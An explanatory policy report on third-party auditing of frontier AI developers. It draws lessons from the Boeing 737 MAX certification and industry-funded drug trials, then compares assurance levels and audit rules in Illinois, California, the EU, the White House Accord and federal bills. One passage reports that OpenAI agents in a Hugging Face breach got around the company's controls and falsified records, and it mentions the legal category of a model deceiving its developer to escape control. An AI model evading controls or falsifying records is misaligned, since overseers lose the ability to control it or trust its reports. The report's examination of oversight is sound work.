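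The Transportation Department's Inspector General found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an existing model. The House Transportation Committee put more of the blame on people, criticising Boeing's management for a lack of transparency and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". Both explanations can be true, since a company can more easily withhold information from a regulator that doesn't know what to ask for.

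Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself. That percentage is a limited measure, because one flight-control system can matter more than thousands of routine parts. They also cite internal surveys in which 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

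In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate important flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each new member of a manufacturer's certification unit, and the agency can fine a company whose managers interfere with the unit's work. The Act also strengthened protection for whistleblowers and limited what the FAA can delegate when a design is new or unusual.

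The law did not quickly solve the problem. Two months after it passed, the Inspector General said the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approved designs, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). That was too soon to judge the new rules. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against members of the unit, although managers could still do so through decisions on pay and layoffs.

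AI developers also build new models on old ones and sometimes rely on the earlier model's tests, as Google did with Deep Think. A developer can make a model much more dangerous by giving it new tools or more computing power, as Boeing made its plane more dangerous by expanding MCAS. An AI regulator would need enough experts of its own to notice which changes mattered, even if it let the developer do most of the testing.

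The FAA had many advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Aviation engineers have decades of crash data, and their rules require that failures that would destroy a plane be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe nearly that well. Commercial flying became extremely safe while manufacturers did much of the certification, so the 737 MAX does not show that delegation must fail. Delegation worked best when the regulator understood the design and the company's staff could safely report bad news.

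### Drug trials paid for by their makers

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that determine whether doctors use their products. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published an updated review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

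Sponsored studies were about 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results, and about 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The effect is much smaller than in Gujarat, but a doctor who read only the sponsored studies would still overrate the drugs.

The comparison is observational, so sponsorship may not have caused the whole difference. Companies may pay for trials of drugs that are already more likely to work. They can also get a favorable result without falsifying anything, by comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one or by not publishing a disappointing trial. Standard checks for poor methods did not explain the difference, and sponsored studies did at least as well on them as other studies.

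An AI assessor could similarly run a careful test of the wrong danger. Reviewers would miss this if they checked only whether the assessor ran the test properly, so they also need to ask who chose the test and which other tests the developer declined to allow. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial.

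The figures from drug trials do not themselves apply to AI. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, and there are thousands of them, so reviewers can compare sponsored and independent studies. AI assessors mostly use indirect tests of harms that have not yet happened, and only a few assessors are allowed access to an unreleased model.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues drew on aviation, financial auditing and several other industries for their January 2026 proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine a whole company, because checking only its best-known product can miss a much riskier internal model, a problem they call "portfolio blindness". OpenAI's unreleased research model in the Hugging Face breach is an example of such a model.

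The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked a company. They do not measure safety, so a company could have a high level even if the auditor is highly confident that its safeguards are terrible. Customers might easily mistake a high level for a good grade.

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, an auditor tests one AI system by sending it prompts. The auditor can try several versions, switch some safety filters on and off, and read the model's written reasoning. It also receives some internal documents and interviews key staff, but mostly has to trust that this information is accurate. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits of this kind.

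An AAL-2 auditor relies less on what the company says. It can see some of a model's inner workings, remove all the safeguards, and read samples of training logs and of records of computer use and important decisions. It interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the company's own tests, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. This moderate level of assurance should expose careless work and selective reporting of good results, but it could still miss a secret training run or a well-planned fraud.

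AAL-3, high assurance, would give auditors full access to every model and the right to investigate any system or decision. They would monitor the company continuously and check its use of computing power for signs of undisclosed training. If the company made an important change, its certification would automatically lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditors had reviewed the change. The auditors could catch most concealment, but they would still have to trust that their monitoring tools worked and that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

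At AAL-4, very high assurance, auditors assume the company may be doing everything it can to cheat. Several independently selected teams would make unannounced inspections, and the computers would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving evidence. Employees could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

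| Level | Time needed | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Both dates in 2027 depended on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Since October, METR has had much of the access at Anthropic that AAL-2 calls for. AAL-2 would still be inadequate for someone who suspected a developer of deliberately hiding something, because an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it.

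### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

Under the proposal, lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and their firms could not get much of their income from one client. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop for an auditor with lenient terms. An oversight body, modelled on the one that inspects American financial auditors, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It might also have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the pollution readings.

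Auditors would also have to keep consulting separate from auditing. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Accenture's business of helping companies adopt Claude raises a similar concern.

Limiting an auditor's dependence on any one client will be difficult in such a small industry. In other fields, regulators often worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take work from other AI companies.

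A flat fee does not stop an auditor from hoping for future work, so Brundage and colleagues say that someone other than the audited company must pay for AAL-3 audits. The possible sources they list are insurers, companies that use AI in sensitive work, an industry levy, and a fund managed by a regulator. They do not pick one because there is little evidence on which works best, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

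Insurers have reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But a policy normally has a maximum payout, so an insurer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times that amount or a thousand times. Business customers mainly want to know whether a product is safe for them. A levy or a regulator's fund could pay for work on dangers to everyone else, as long as the AI companies did not control how the money was spent.

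Changing who pays would not be enough if developers still chose their auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at participating plants, and any of them could take the same readings. AI evaluators are much harder to swap. A lottery between SecureBio and Apollo Research, for example, could easily send the wrong specialists. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn about a client, as they would at a frontier developer.

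A workable version for AI might have an outside body keep a list of qualified assessors for each kind of risk and assign the developer one from the appropriate list for several years. The developer could object to an assessor on security grounds, but would have to give the body its reasons. If a list had only two or three names, the developer might still get the assessor it wanted by objecting to the others, so the body would need the power to overrule objections.

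### Cost, secrecy and immature standards

The largest developers can easily afford these audits. Anthropic expects to spend about $200 million a year on its work with Accenture. At $1 million each, that would pay for 200 AAL-2 audits a year, far more than the industry needs or could staff. It would still pay for 20 if the true cost were ten times higher.

Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a start-up might not launch a product if it could not afford even a basic audit, and they have no fixed answer on where to set the threshold. Auditors also face a financial risk, because a developer could sue over a critical report that hurt its share price. A small non-profit auditor might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems for that reason. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted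 practices, but warn that victims must still have someone to hold responsible.

Other industries have ways to limit the leaks that developers fear. Companies considering a merger often use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would give them an unfair advantage. AI companies could also make auditors work on monitored computers or divide the most sensitive information among several people. But the more they divide it, the harder it is for anyone to judge the company as a whole, which is the main purpose of the audit.

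The lack of settled standards is the most serious objection, and Brundage and colleagues accept it. If regulators set detailed rules now, developers may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer, and the rules could be out of date within months. If the rules are vague, developers can look for an auditor who interprets them generously. Even after more than a century of financial auditing, inspectors still complain that auditors follow checklists and miss larger problems.

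Brundage and colleagues want the standards to fix the goals of an audit and let auditors update their methods. That is sensible, but it gives auditors a lot of discretion, which makes it more important that the developer does not choose them. Some checks need much less discretion. An auditor can already find out whether a developer ran the tests it described, whether customers are using the version it tested, and whether managers followed their own rules for approving a release. Long before anyone agrees on how to measure whether a model is safe, a second auditor could repeat a random sample of those checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

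## Audit laws in Illinois, California and the European Union, and the White House Accord

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer will choose and pay the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the rules that led to many false reports. California has written rules for AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one. The European Union has given its own officials the power to test models, and the White House has relied on a promise from six companies.

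### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It was the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of every "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

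Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results. The Act does not define "financial interest". If the term covers only things like shares and loans, Accenture could audit Anthropic while earning money from helping companies install Claude. The Act also sets no limit on how long a developer can keep the same auditor, whereas even Gujarat's old rules required a plant to change auditors after three years.

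The auditor must receive all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. But the Act mentions only "materials", so an auditor who wanted to test a model or interview an engineer might have to rely on the developer's goodwill.

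Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) rightly describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, but the auditor verifies only compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The developer still writes the framework, so vague promises would make the audit easier to pass. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. This assessment may expose problems that a vague framework would hide.

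Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Unlike METR's arrangement with Anthropic, the Act does not give the auditor a right to dispute redactions publicly.

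State officials, too, are entitled only to the redacted report. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain one, but they did not require the developer to provide it. The omission is a serious weakness, because officials could keep the developer's secrets confidential.

If the auditor finds a serious breach, it must explain the breach in its report and include any recommendations for improvement. The developer doesn't have to follow the recommendations or stop using the model. But a developer that breaks its own framework violates the Act, and the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour. It would probably lose more from a public report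 that it had broken its own safety rules, as long as the damaging passages weren't redacted.

The Act also covers some dangers that an annual audit would catch too late. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Most categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, so the Hugging Face breach would not fit them. It might fit the category for a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did get around its controls and falsify records, but OpenAI would initially have decided whether the incident met that definition.

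### California's verifiers and auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 began as a much more ambitious plan to let licensed private organisations do part of the government's work. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had proposed a similar system in 2019, in which the government would set the goals and private regulators would compete to find the best ways of meeting them.

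The version of SB 813 introduced in February 2025 would have had California's attorney general designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* adds that certification might have protected developers in lawsuits over harm their models caused. By January 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission on AI safety to designate "independent verification organisations". The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such organisations, as the source of that version. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* shows that a later version still included the commission, along with assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Legislators dropped both before passing the bill.

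Only a voluntary scheme for approving auditors remains. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organisation and how it can lose that status. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The verifier must be free of the company's control and must not depend on it for operations or management. It will report to the state every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but doesn't have to report what it found at any company.

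No developer has to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system was audited under the state's standards, but the audit does not settle the case.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, argues that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks (quoted in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The wider case for private verifiers is that legislators can't rewrite a law every time a better test appears, and that state agencies struggle to match the salaries AI companies pay. A private organisation could hire the experts and update its tests while officials checked its work.

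The main fear is that verifiers would compete for customers by being lenient. Suppose two verifiers each charge $1 million, and a delayed release would cost the developer $100 million. If the strict verifier has a 20% chance of causing a delay and the lenient one has a 5% chance, the developer's expected cost, including the fee, is $21 million with the strict verifier and $6 million with the lenient one. Even if the strict verifier worked for free, the developer would expect to save money by hiring the lenient one.

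The state could remove lenient verifiers, but it would first have to identify them. The researchers in Gujarat caught dishonest auditors by having tests repeated, and SB 813 does not require a second verifier to repeat any. Dropping the legal protection made a certificate worth less. That probably reduced the problem, because developers have less reason to look for a lenient verifier, but it also gave them less reason to hire any verifier.

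AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law must first join a public registry. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't check their own work or have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This rule is broader than Illinois's, and Accenture's work with Claude might well break it.

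Auditors also can't assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job at the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends. Accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of some of these.

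The auditor gives its report to the company, which doesn't have to publish it. The report must list the faults the auditor found and any gaps in the auditor's access. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

At a committee hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supports AB 1405, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that a registry was premature because nobody had objective standards for judging AI auditors, Citizen Portal reports. The enacted law partly reflects this objection, since it requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". A registry without standards can still exclude auditors with obvious conflicts of interest, but it can't show that the others are competent.

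Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an outside audit. AB 1405 therefore sets conditions for a kind of audit that SB 53 does not yet require of frontier developers. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two new laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

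### The European Union's three sets of rules

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of Illinois's, and it applies regardless of the developer's revenue. Since August 2025, developers that sell such models in the EU have had to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not require developers to hire anyone outside the company, and its preamble says that the testing can be internal or independent.

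The Code of Practice contains a more specific promise. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. They can skip the outside tests if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full assessment. They can also skip them if they searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

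There are good reasons for both exceptions. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and they should not spend weeks on a small update to a familiar model. But the developer first decides whether a model is similar enough to qualify for an exception, and Google's dispute with the Midas Project over Deep Think shows how open to dispute that decision can be. A developer could also use the search exception as an excuse after offering evaluators too little time or unattractive terms.

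The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. California's SB 813 uses very similar wording but omits "financial", because the state lets verifiers take payment from the companies they assess. Under the Code, a single fee would not necessarily make an evaluator dependent on a developer, but an evaluator that got most of its income from the developer would probably not meet the definition.

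Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information and time. They also agree that, once a model is on sale, they will give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. The Commission could now ask OpenAI whether the few days that Apollo Research and SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra were adequate under the Code.

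The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough. It can appoint outside experts, who must be independent of AI providers, and demand access to the model, including its source code, through software interfaces or other technical means. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

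If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict sales of the model or order the developer to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times Illinois's maximum penalty for a repeated violation.

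The Commission has the access and legal power that private evaluators lack, and developers do not choose it. But the AI Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, and few officials anywhere have the skills to test a frontier model. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it would probably not have reached the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

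### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman signed for the company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

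Each company promised four layers of checks. It will monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking, and have an internal team confirm that this monitoring works. It will also work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who will assess whether the monitoring works (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

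The Accord does not specify what makes an auditor independent, what the auditor may see or whether it can publish anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no set testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly consultant whose report only the board would read.

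Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. The Accord's scope supports his view, because the promise covers training as well as deployment and so applies to unreleased models that the EU's rules might miss. The signatories also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which will make it harder for them to argue later that outside audits are unworkable.

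### The terms side by side

| Instrument | Who is covered | Who chooses and pays the assessor | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Developer chooses and pays | No financial interest in each other; fee not tied to results |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want the state's designation | Hiring is voluntary; the assessed company may pay | No operational or management dependence; fee not tied to results |
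| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law | Not specified; reasonable pay allowed | No relationship likely to impair judgment; limits on recent employees |
| EU AI Act's duties | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developer may do its own tests | No outside assessor required |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with such models | Signatory chooses; payment not specified | No financial, operational or management dependence |
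| Commission's evaluations | General-purpose models on the EU market | Commission chooses, at public expense | Outside experts must be independent of AI providers |
| White House Accord | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Company chooses; payment not specified | "Independent", without a definition |

| Instrument | Access owed | Publication | After a bad finding | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
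| Illinois SB 315 | Unredacted materials reasonably needed | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Recommendations; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Not specified | No duty to publish results | Nothing automatic; courts may consider the audit | State criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Not specified; auditor must report gaps | Auditor's registration, but not the audit | Auditor suggests remedies where appropriate | January 2029 |
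| EU AI Act's duties | Documents for the Commission on request | No duty to publish test results | Developer must reduce systemic risks; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Adequate access, information and time | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Signatory must bring the risk to a level it judges acceptable | 2025 |
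| Commission's evaluations | The model, including source code | No duty to publish | Commission can require fixes, restrict sales or order withdrawal | August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Not specified | Not specified | Board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems | Signed September 2026; no deadline |

### Company-led checks and state laws

Companies can arrange checks much faster than legislators can require them. METR was working inside Anthropic in October 2026, more than a year before Illinois's audits begin, and its contract gives it better access than the Illinois law guarantees. A company and an evaluator can also change their methods whenever they find a better test. But Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, and voluntary checks are least effective at the companies that most need them. Google, Meta and xAI have not yet announced any embedded evaluators.

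The main argument for state law is that states have acted and Congress has not. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told a panel on 1 December that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can learn from. Fiefia would still have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

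Fiefia has seen how Washington can influence the states without a federal law. His bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

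At the same panel, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued that companies need one national standard because inconsistent state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

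This argument is much weaker for frontier audits than for AI laws in general. States passed 131 AI laws in 2025, on many subjects, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois, California and New York use the same basic template for frontier developers. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, so frontier developers have no conflicting audit duties. Businesses with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the audit. The argument will get stronger if other states add audits with different rules. Illinois has tried to limit that problem by letting developers follow a federal standard instead, if that standard requires audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

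### Federal bills and the override of state laws

OpenAI argues in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that the federal government has resources no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in weapons of mass destruction. No state can easily match them. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's plan reads like a list of obligations, though some of them, including third-party audits, depend on steps it does not spell out. For example, an audit can't mean much until someone decides what the auditor should measure.

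Several federal proposals would require audits while stopping states from requiring their own. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of frontier developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)), and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Fiefia said in December that three years is a very long time in AI.

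Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would revive part of California's abandoned plan by using licensed assessors. They would judge whether a safety framework is good enough, which is harder and more useful than checking whether a developer followed it. But as introduced, the bill would also have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, incident reporting and third-party audits. That bar could easily have covered Illinois's audits, which had not begun.

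On 19 November Trahan released a summary of changes that would replace this ban with a minimum standard, so that states could keep laws that protect people better. She has not released the full text, and courts might still have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, if Illinois let the developer choose its auditor but required more disclosure than the federal law, it would be unclear which law protected people better.

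Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also gained six governorships, and Lau and colleagues expect states may act faster than Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but also that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take office in January must be reintroduced, and Trump can veto what the new Congress passes.

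Congress has so far resisted overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Trump responded that December with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so Illinois could face a lawsuit over its audit law even if Congress doesn't override it.

### Testing by the government itself

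Like UK AISI, American government testers need no fees from developers and can use secret intelligence. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a system for federal officials to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that developers could choose whether to take part. A month would be several times as long as SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra, but a developer that expected a bad result could decline to take part or release the model anyway.

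The public also can't tell how strict the tests are. On 9 September a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework behind the order, and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Officials have good reason to keep test questions about weapons secret, but not the rules for who runs the tests or what happens when a model fails.

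A government can assign auditors instead of testing every model itself or letting the developer choose the tester. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law. It could collect the auditors' pay the same way, assign the auditors itself and require them to give officials the unredacted report. The legislature has until January 2028 to make those changes before the first audits fall due.
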